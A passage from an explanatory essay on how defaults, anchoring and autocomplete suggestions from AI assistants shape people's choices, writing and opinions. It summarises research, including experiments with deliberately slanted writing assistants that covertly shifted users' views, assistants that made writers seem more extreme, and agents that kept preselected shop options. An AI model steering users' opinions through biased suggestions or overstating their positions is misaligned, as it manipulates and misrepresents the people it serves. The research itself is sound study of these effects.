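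Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that employees know their own best option better than the company does. They think this assumption is reasonable for savings rates but not for investment funds, where a good default is probably better than making people choose.

### Ten toasts

The same trade-off appears if ten users each ask for a wedding toast without mentioning a length. One wants 1 minute, one wants 2, and so on up to 10, and each asks for a change only if the toast is more than 2 minutes off. If the assistant writes 5-minute toasts, the five users who want 3 to 7 minutes keep theirs, and the other five ask for a change.

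Now suppose the ten users have the same ideal lengths but hold them loosely, and only complain if the toast is more than 4 minutes off:

| Default length | Keep it if they tolerate 2 minutes | Keep it if they tolerate 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 10 minutes | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 13 minutes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The 5-minute default now looks much more successful, although it is exactly as far from what each user wanted as before. In the first column, the 13-minute default is so far off that everyone has to say what they want, so it acts as an active choice. Carroll and colleagues likewise treat active choice as a default so bad that nobody keeps it.

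Defaults also move people more when their preferences are looser. With the 10-minute default, the average toast is 5.8 minutes long if users accept a length up to 2 minutes from the one they want, and 6.5 if they accept up to 4, compared with the 5.5 they wanted on average. Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) advise organisations that want to raise an average, such as a savings rate, to place a weak default just above the options that many people would choose for themselves, and a strong default well above them.

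Some users have no length in mind. Suppose this is true of four of the ten, the ones who would have said 1, 2, 8 and 9 minutes if pressed, and that they keep any toast of a sensible length. The others again accept a toast within 2 minutes of the length they want. Nine of the ten now keep the 5-minute default, but four of those nine would have kept a 3-minute or a 7-minute toast just as happily. A product team could easily miss this and take the result as proof that 5 minutes is the right length.

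The theory of optimal defaults doesn't cover these four users, because it assumes that each person's best option stays the same over time and that the default doesn't change their idea of it. Requiring an active choice doesn't necessarily help them either. When Virginia required people to say whether they wanted to be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

### How an assistant's defaults differ from a form's

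A pension form with "3%" already filled in shows the employee that she has a choice and what will happen if she does nothing. A toast drafted by an AI assistant doesn't mark its choices this way. The brother can see that the toast mentions the bicycle, but nothing in it shows him that it could have left out his childhood altogether.

One answer can also contain many of these choices. If a toast settles 20 details and the brother has an 80% chance of noticing each one as a choice, he will notice 16 on average. The chance that he notices all 20 is about 1% (0.8²⁰), assuming that noticing one doesn't make him more likely to notice the next. Active choice can't fix this on its own, because few people want to answer 20 questions before getting a toast. By contrast, the employees in Carroll and colleagues' study had to fill in only one extra form, about a decision worth thousands of dollars.

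The assistant also sets new defaults for each request. A company's pension default is the same for every new employee, so employees can compare their experiences and economists can measure its effects. When an assistant writes a toast, it usually doesn't list the alternatives it could have used. But an assistant can easily tailor defaults to individuals, which Carroll and colleagues note that employers rarely do, partly because they worry about the legal consequences of treating employees unequally. If the brother mentions that six other people are speaking, the assistant can write something short, and the default will be closer to what he wants.

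An assistant's defaults are also easy to change. Typing "Make it shorter" takes a few seconds, so effort should hold people back much less than it does with a pension. But this only helps users who notice the default and have an opinion about it. The other explanations may matter more here. People may ask an assistant for a toast because they aren't sure how to write one, like the employees who copied the preset investment fund. They may assume that the assistant included a childhood story because good toasts have one. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well on people who distrust whoever set them, so a sceptical user would probably keep fewer. The assistant also returns the whole toast at once, and a user in a hurry may decide on it quickly. White and colleagues found that defaults are strongest when people decide quickly.

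None of these studies involved an AI assistant, so any claim about how strongly people stick to its defaults is inferred from other settings. Most likely, users quickly correct the details they can see and care about, such as length, and keep most of the others.

### When an agent meets someone else's default

People also have AI agents shop and fill in forms for them on websites that have their own defaults. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether preset options influence the agents. They built a simulated online grocery shop with two products in each of six categories, such as milk and coffee. They then told 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to choose their preferred product in each category for a meal with friends.

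In one version of the shop, one product in each category was already selected when the page opened. The researchers varied which product this was so that its quality couldn't affect the result, and an agent that ignored the preselection would have kept it half the time. Agents kept it about 92% of the time with step-by-step reasoning switched off and about 86% of the time when set to reason at length. The reduction came mainly from the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, went from 84% to 48%, roughly chance. But when the shop instead marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

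Halimeh and colleagues note that the agents responded more strongly than people had in the experiment the study copied. But the user in their scenario had expressed no preference between the products, so an agent that kept the preselected milk wasn't going against the user's wishes. The study shows how agents handle details that users leave open, not whether they would give up something a user had asked for.

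The wording of a default can matter more than which model the agent uses. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested seven models on two games about shared resources. In one, each of four players decides how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a common pool that loses value as the group takes more. They measured the probability a model gave to each number, then added a line with a number already filled in and measured again. They used the increase in that number's probability to measure how strongly the default influenced the model.

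In the pool game, the average increase was 70 percentage points when the line ended "The system suggests" followed by the number and an invitation to choose, and 42 points when it described the number as shown by default and told the model to "select whatever number you prefer". In the other game, where players contribute to a common fund, the increases were 32 and 15 points. The wording changed individual models' choices much more. With 18 filled in, Llama 3.3 was almost certain to choose 18 under three of the four wordings and almost certain not to under "whatever number you prefer". The researchers could only use models whose probabilities were available, which excluded Claude and Gemini, and they turned off reasoning in the GPT models. They also cite a June 2026 study by Cherep, Maes and Singh, which found that nudges can influence AI agents substantially more than people.

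Agents therefore add another place where a default can settle what the user left open. Someone who asks an agent to "get some milk" may not care which brand arrives. The agent has little reason to prefer one either, so it will probably take the carton the shop preselected, much as coding agents copied the files around them when not told otherwise. The user may never see the page where the shop made that choice.

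## Anchoring: the first answer as a reference point

Anchoring is the influence of a first value or example on later judgments. Unlike a default, it affects people who change what the assistant gives them. Suppose the brother does change his toast, and this time nobody has set a time limit. If the assistant's draft runs to seven minutes, he finds it long, cuts it to five and is satisfied. If the draft runs to two minutes, he finds it thin, adds a story and stops at three. He rejects the assistant's length in both cases, but his final length still depends on it.

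An anchor can influence people's estimates even when it is obviously meaningless. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the number of countries. People who had seen higher numbers on the wheel gave higher estimates.

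### Two explanations

One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems acceptable. If any length from three to five minutes would suit the brother, he stops at five when he starts from seven and at three when he starts from two. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the high prices for long-shot bets in the same way.

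The other explanation, which Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack developed, is selective recall. To judge whether an anchor could be right, people look for reasons it might be, which then come to mind more easily. While the brother wonders whether seven minutes is too long, he remembers an uncle's long speech that everyone enjoyed, and he is still thinking of it when he picks a length.

Both explanations may be true. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that adjustment mostly explains cases where people supply their own starting point. For example, someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776 and work forward. Selective recall fits better when someone else supplies the anchor, as an assistant does. Thinking longer about an assistant's draft may therefore not help much, and looking for reasons why it is wrong may work better.

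### A keyboard and an unpleasant noise

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether anchors influence how much people value things, as well as their estimates of facts such as the number of African countries. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase.

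Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But nearly all of them valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They knew which they preferred but had little idea what either was worth to them. The researchers call this coherent arbitrariness.

The students may have been swayed because they knew too little about keyboards, so the next experiment let people sample what they would be pricing. The participants, 132 people who were mostly students, first listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. The researchers asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The average was 40 cents after the low anchor,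 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no anchor. All three groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

The first anchor also outweighed later ones. Another 44 students priced three noises, and before each one the researchers asked them about a sum of money. For half the students the sums were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and for the other half the order was reversed. By the third noise, both groups had considered all three sums, and those who started at 90 cents had most recently considered 10. They still asked for more than the other group (63 cents versus 45). If drafts work like prices, an assistant's first draft may keep its influence through several rounds of revision.

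In a version that used social security numbers as anchors, the researchers also asked people to rank the noise against nuisances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchor changed the payment people wanted but made no detectable difference to the ranking. A long draft might similarly change the length the brother settles on without changing how much he enjoys long speeches.

### A weaker replication

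Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*. People who saw the high anchor asked for about 29% more than those who saw the low one. This was roughly half the original difference and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.25). They argue that first findings deserve caution, especially when studies are small and many researchers are working on the same question.

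Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new result was too imprecise to count as a failure. It was consistent both with no effect and with an effect larger than the original. Nearly half the prices in the repeat were 10 cents or less, which makes an anchoring effect hard to detect. If an anchor raised someone's price from 3 cents to 6, that person might round both to 5. Simonsohn and colleagues also reported successful repeats of the social security experiment, including one by another team that used real purchases.

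The same blog has since published what it calls evidence of fraud in a well-known 2002 study of procrastination that Ariely co-wrote. Those posts concern different data, but they make independent replications of the anchoring work more important. The anchoring effect looks dependable, but one class of 55 students can't establish how large it is.

### Weight of advice

A social security number tells you nothing about keyboards, whereas an assistant's suggestion may be good advice. Researchers who study advice measure how far it moves someone:

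weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the brother thinks three minutes is right, the assistant suggests seven, and he settles on four. The weight of advice is (4 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.25, so he has moved a quarter of the way. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1. A high weight can be reasonable. If an adviser is as accurate as you are and reached their view independently, it makes sense to go halfway, because averaging the two estimates cancels some of the error in each.

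Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. They used a normalized version of the measure, which always falls between 0 and 1:

normalized weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The two versions agree when the final answer lies between the initial one and the advice, but not otherwise. If the brother starts at three minutes and the assistant suggests seven, they give:

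| Final length | Weight of advice | Normalized version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 minutes | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 2 minutes | −0.25 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the brother has moved away from the advice, but the normalized version still counts this as slight reliance on it.

### Pathologists and an AI estimate

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

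The normalized weight averaged 0.51 and was higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48). Nobody judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation between looks, which the normalized measure counts as reliance. A separate analysis that tracked direction gave the person's first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. When the AI's estimate was less accurate than the person's own, it still had a weight of 0.30, which a more careful second look can't easily explain.

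The AI made people more accurate on average. Without the countdown, their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But in 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), someone whose initial estimate was on the correct side of a threshold used in genetic testing followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI corrected a mistake.

More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Across four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15, the normalized weight was 0.06 lower with each step up. Staff who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But those who were more confident while using it relied on it more, with the weight 0.08 higher for each extra point on a five-point confidence scale. Average confidence also rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when staff used the AI, so some of a user's certainty after seeing an assistant's answer may come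 from the assistant. More than half of the staff had over 15 years of experience, so someone writing their first wedding toast may rely on a suggestion much more.

### AI summaries in search results

A first answer can also influence opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their main hypotheses in advance. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Most of the pages included an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that described only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the same results with no summary.

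Summaries of benefits made people's attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Summaries of harms also lowered people's intention to consume the product and shifted their support for restrictions, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes further than one in the middle, by 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though the difference for benefits could be chance on its own. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. The effect of position on attitudes is the part of the result closest to anchoring, since a summary in the middle of the page can persuade people too. Summaries of benefits also had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. Everyone answered straight after reading a static page, so the study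 can't show whether the effects last.

### Design fixation

Designers have a version of this problem called design fixation, the tendency to stick to familiar ideas or to an example they have just seen. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many chatbot characters as they could. The brief included an example character with 14 distinctive features. A third of the participants worked without help, a third could use Google image search and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

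The researchers counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a typical sketch had roughly 24% of them with no tool, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney, so most of the increase came from looking at pictures of any kind. The Midjourney group also produced fewer and less varied sketches than the group without help, though the evidence for this was weaker, and its ideas were slightly less original. Some participants seemed to shift their attention from the researchers' example to Midjourney's images, which the researchers call "fixation displacement".

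This early evidence comes from a small study that used a 2023 version of Midjourney, and newer work is more favourable. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports that AI reduced fixation and made ideas more creative at the brainstorming stage, for both design students and novices. But students who used AI to produce the finished design took 57% longer than those without it, and their work was no more creative. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer AI tool found a similar pattern. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers’ cognitive load* (2026) also found AI images most useful for generating ideas.

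These results may not conflict, since an image generator could give people a wider range of ideas than they would have had alone while still keeping them close to an example they saw at the start. *Fixation by Design*, in Harvard Design Magazine, raises the concern that the first generated image becomes the anchor, often with no clear moment when the designer decides to go along with it.

### Users with no initial judgment

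Calculating weight of advice requires an initial estimate, and the brother may not have one. If he accepts the seven-minute draft without ever having thought about length, an observer can record only that he agreed. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers as the keyboard experiment, suggests that people may not even know whether a familiar experience is pleasant.

A researcher could ask him to write down a length before he sees the draft. But Ariely and colleagues argue that a person's first answer becomes a precedent for later ones, so if he writes "three minutes" he may hold to it. The researcher would then be measuring how far he moved from an answer he gave only because the researcher asked.

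Asking the assistant first does seem to change the result. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people thought of arguments for a health claim. Half could use a language model from the start, while the others had to write three ideas of their own first. The second group produced more ideas, and their wording was less like the model's. The three required ideas may explain some of the difference in number. Still, studies that collect people's own judgment first, as the pathology study did, may understate how much an assistant influences people who go straight to it.

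Researchers can also measure anchoring without a starting value by randomly giving people different anchors and comparing the groups, as Ariely and colleagues did with the noise. The gap in average prices divided by the gap between the anchors is (59.6 − 39.8) / (50 − 10) = 0.49, so the prices moved about half as far as the anchors did.

A wedding story has no such scale, but researchers could still count how many people tell each story. Suppose 100 brothers get a draft about the bicycle and another 100 get one about a long car journey. If 70 of the first group and 10 of the second tell the bicycle story at the wedding, the choice of draft has made a difference of 60 percentage points. This comparison can't show which of the 70 would have told it anyway. A third group with no draft would show what brothers come up with on their own, but if a man has no favourite story, starting without a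 draft also influences which one he tells.

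## Suggestions during writing and the feeling of authorship

Some assistants suggest text without being asked. In an email program or word processor with autocomplete, grey text appears when the writer pauses, and the writer can press tab to accept it. Suppose the brother writes his toast this way. He types "My sister has always been" and pauses, and the program suggests "the one who picked me up when I fell off my bicycle". He accepts it, changes "picked me up" to "laughed", and goes on to describe the street. He could reject a finished draft as somebody else's work, but these suggestions come one at a time, mixed with his own words, while he is still deciding what to say.

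### Reactive writing

Classical theories hold that a writer starts from a topic, searches memory for ideas and then turns them into sentences. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) argue that autocomplete disturbs this order. They asked 19 people in the US and UK to write about social media's effect on society with an assistant that suggested a continuation when the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers had prompted the model to favour one side of the question. Immediately afterwards, they replayed each session to its writer, stopping at particular moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

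The interviews suggest a three-step sequence that begins when the writer's attention moves to the suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, described pausing to compose a thought when a sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Others said that reading a sentence and deciding whether they agreed with it took less effort than coming up with one.

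The writer then decides whether to keep the suggestion, and usually does unless they disagree with it. They are now asking "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think?", and it is much easier to agree with a sentence than to work out their own view. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Two others came to trust the assistant enough to press tab before they had finished reading a suggestion. If the brother asks only whether he agrees, he will accept almost any true story about his sister.

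Finally, the writer personalizes the text they have kept. One participant accepted "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because it seemed too strong, and then added a personal experience to explain the claim. Edits like this changed the wording, and sometimes the strength of the claim, but usually left the main idea in place.

Rejecting a suggestion didn't always end its influence. Two participants disliked what the assistant offered and wrote against it, so they were still writing about a topic it had raised. Three of the 19 participants, including one of those two, found the assistant a constant intrusion.

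Most participants nevertheless felt in control, because they could refuse or change anything. One said they were not influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions, although the assistant had still determined which ones they saw. The trip planners who used CoTrace had also misjudged how much they and the assistant each contributed.

### Topics in the writers' own words

Interviews capture what people remember of their thinking, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions. The logs came from an experiment that used the same task, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Of the writers, 462 had no assistant, 423 had one that favoured social media and 406 had one that criticised it.

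People writing with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Part of the reason is the time they spent evaluating suggestions, which the researchers conservatively estimate at about 40 seconds. That is the difference between the roughly 110 seconds that suggestions were on the screen and the 72 seconds they would have been visible during the pauses of people writing alone.

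They then used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as "Addiction and distraction". In the group with the critical assistant, that topic made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. The researchers ran the analysis twice, once on whole essays and once on only the words that people had typed themselves:

| Measure | Whole essay | Words the writer typed |
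|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions is 10 points higher | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times higher | 1.65 times higher |

Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 20% of people would have written about a topic anyway, multiplying the odds by 3.97 raises that share to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 raises it to about 29%.

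These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. Autocomplete continues what a person has already typed, so someone writing about addiction will see more suggestions about addiction, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned their assistants. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections than people with no assistant, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

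### Whether opinions change too

A writer could accept a suggestion without changing their mind. Jakesch and colleagues were the first to test this for AI-assisted writing. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock social media post with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The software added a hidden instruction to each person's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. Of the complete sentences the model suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

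People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants had small effects on survey answers (d = 0.22 for the positive one and 0.19 for the critical one).

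Haste explains only part of the effect on the essays. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half that size among those who took four to six minutes. Most people didn't notice the slant. The suggestions were called unbalanced by 10% of people when the assistant's side matched their own view and by 30% when it didn't. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Waldron also reports that the team got a similar result with another topic.

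Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view at the start might have committed them to it. These answers also differed slightly depending on the assistant, even though participants were randomly assigned, so people may have misremembered their original views.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this problem in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), which consists of two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

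*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Others read a list of the AI's arguments first, then wrote without autocomplete. On a five-point scale, people who used autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position afterward than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted no suggested words.

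In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some of them wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant typing "In my view" and the AI suggesting a continuation that said the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards the position it favoured, while the control group's did not.

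The researchers warned some of these people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, but neither measure reduced the shift. Science News reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The weaker effect of the list suggests that the AI's arguments alone don't account for the whole shift, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of it to people working the AI's views into their own writing. Timing and repetition may also matter, since people read the list once, before they started, whereas suggestions arrived repeatedly when they had stopped to think. The writing explanation also doesn't easily explain why people who accepted no suggestions shifted too. They may still have written about the suggested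 topics, since Bhat and colleagues found in their logs that people often took up a suggested topic in their own words.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or recall the AI's arguments more easily. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

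### Biased assistants and ordinary ones

Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in all of these experiments, and Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all three papers. The experiments show that autocomplete can change people's stated opinions in either direction without most of them noticing, but not that autocomplete in an ordinary email program does so, because it may not consistently favor one side.

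Jakesch and colleagues' early trials suggest that an ordinary assistant would push users less than the one in their study. With only one instruction at the start of the text, the model's suggestions tended to agree with people who argued strongly for the opposite view. To keep the model on its assigned side, the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the last sentence each person had written. So people with firm opinions will often get suggestions that agree with them, but the model's own tendencies will matter more when someone has typed only "In my view" and given it no opinion to follow.

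The best evidence on ordinary assistants comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Then Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, all since superseded, wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

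People made changes only 23% of the time, mostly minor ones. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But when more than 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, they judged the AI-assisted writers to be just over 4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. All three models had the same general tendency. The distortions were smaller, but still present, when the model's task was only to "improve" or "rewrite" a paragraph the person had already finished.

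Most people said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up study, showing people a pop-up notice that AI tends to do this made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues also tried telling the model to preserve the person's position, which didn't help. A more elaborate method had the model write several versions and picked the one that a second model predicted would distort the person's position least. It cut the extra extremity by more than half, but the share of cases in which people preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%. The less extreme versions also sounded less clear and confident, qualities people liked.

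The assistants expressed people's views more strongly than the people had themselves, whichever side they took, and did so most for those who had sounded unsure. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained about 18 points with AI help, compared with under 3 for those near the top. Some of that gap probably reflects noise in the ratings, but the pattern matters for half-formed intentions because AI help can make a tentative view look settled. Röttger and colleagues didn't measure whether the writers' own opinions became firmer to match. The experiments with biased assistants make that plausible, though nobody has shown it in this setting.

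Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. That is probably a sensible habit, but the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also wrote down their own thoughts first, and they still chose the AI's version most of the time.

### Choice blindness

People can sincerely defend a choice they never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but in three of 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study, reports that people missed 87% of these swaps at the time,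 and that 70% remained undetected at the end of the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the swapped photograph had.

The effect extends to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral questions and secretly reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

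Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the same method to text written by AI, asking 50 people to read pairs of AI responses, pick the better one and explain why. In a fifth of the rounds, the page asking for reasons showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. People objected to only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

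The 91% figure probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. About 40% of Wu's participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards although they had not objected to a single swap. Some participants' explanations drew on the response they had originally chosen. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 study that measured people's pupils, argues that people detect some swaps without saying so. People may stay quiet out of politeness, or because they don't care enough to object. Wu's participants also had little reason to hold strong preferences. They agreed with the existing ratings of the same responses only 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

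Unlike the participants in these experiments, the brother is not deceived about which suggestion he accepted. The experiments are still relevant to how much his explanation can tell anyone. If a friend asks why he chose the bicycle story, he might say that it shows how patient his sister was with him. He may mean it, and it may be a good reason to tell the story. But people can also give good reasons for choosing a photograph they turned down, so his answer is weak evidence that the idea started with him, or that he would have picked it from a longer list. The same doubt applies to the reasons people gave Bhat and colleagues in interviews for accepting a suggestion.

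Wu cites research in which the swaps also influenced later behaviour. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen kept preferring it in later choices, and swapped answers to political questions shifted people's voting intentions.

### Liking what you chose

Researchers have long studied whether people come to like something more because they chose it. Jack Brehm published the first such experiment in 1956. In these experiments, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable feeling of inconsistency that people reduce by deciding that the option they gave up was worse than they had thought. Another is that people infer what they like from what they do, as they might infer someone else's preferences.

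Either would help explain why writers endorse an accepted suggestion as their own view. But Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's method would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed.

Suppose the brother's liking for the bicycle story is always 7.4 out of 10 and his liking for the car journey is always 6.6. His ratings vary a little with his mood, and on Monday he gives both a 7. On Wednesday he has to choose, and he will probably pick the bicycle because he likes it more. When he rates them again on Friday, his ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6. The chosen story's rating will have risen by 0.4 and the rejected one's will have fallen by 0.4, as the theory predicts, even though his liking for each stayed the same all week. His choice on Wednesday reflected a difference that was already there on Monday but didn't show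 in his ratings.

Chen and Risen supported this with a mathematical proof and two experiments. Ratings of the items moved apart in the expected direction even when people gave both sets of ratings before choosing, so the choice could not have caused the change.

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reached the same conclusion by simulating people with fixed preferences. The simulated ratings moved apart after hard choices and barely moved after easy ones. Psychologists had long treated this pattern as support for cognitive dissonance, because a hard choice should cause more discomfort. Izuma and Murayama recommend that researchers stop using the traditional method and re-establish its past findings.

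According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, the critics Sagarin and Skowronski pointed out that the problem shrinks as choices become more random, because a random choice reveals nothing about what someone likes. Randomness affects how large the error is more than whether it exists, since Chen and Risen assume only that preferences guide choices to some extent. In 2015, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof, which the simulation doesn't depend on, was incorrect as stated, although they recovered part of it.

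The most useful reply to Risen and Chen's objection came from experiments with "blind" choices, in which people believe they are choosing but aren't. These choices can't reveal an existing preference, and Risen and Chen accept that this avoids the problem. People's ratings still shifted towards what they thought they had chosen. The swapped photographs work in a similar way, because the experimenter decides what people believe they picked. So choosing probably does change preferences, but the traditional experiments can't show by how much.

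The same problem arises when we judge an assistant's influence from what users accept. If the brother accepts the bicycle story and later calls it his favourite, it may have been his favourite already. Jakesch and colleagues and Williams-Ceci and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by assigning participants at random.

Comparisons within a group don't have that protection. Jakesch and colleagues found the strongest influence among people who often accepted suggestions, and took this as a sign that writing the words had helped change their minds. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions, so some of those who accepted often probably held its view from the start. Prior agreement is a less likely explanation for the shift among people who accepted no suggestions. They probably disagreed with the assistant more than most people did, which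 would make a shift towards its view harder to detect.

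## Whether accepting AI suggestions makes people's work more alike

A brother who writes a wedding speech with an AI assistant may never know whether he would have told a bicycle story without it. The effect is easier to see across many speeches. If bicycle stories appear far more often in speeches written with an assistant than in those written without one, the assistant has changed what people say at weddings, even if every brother is happy with his speech.

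Collective diversity is how much the outputs of many people differ from one another, and a fall in it is called homogenization. An assistant can improve each user's work and still make their work more alike.

### Measuring how alike texts are

Most researchers measure this with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, cosine similarity shows how nearly two arrows point the same way:

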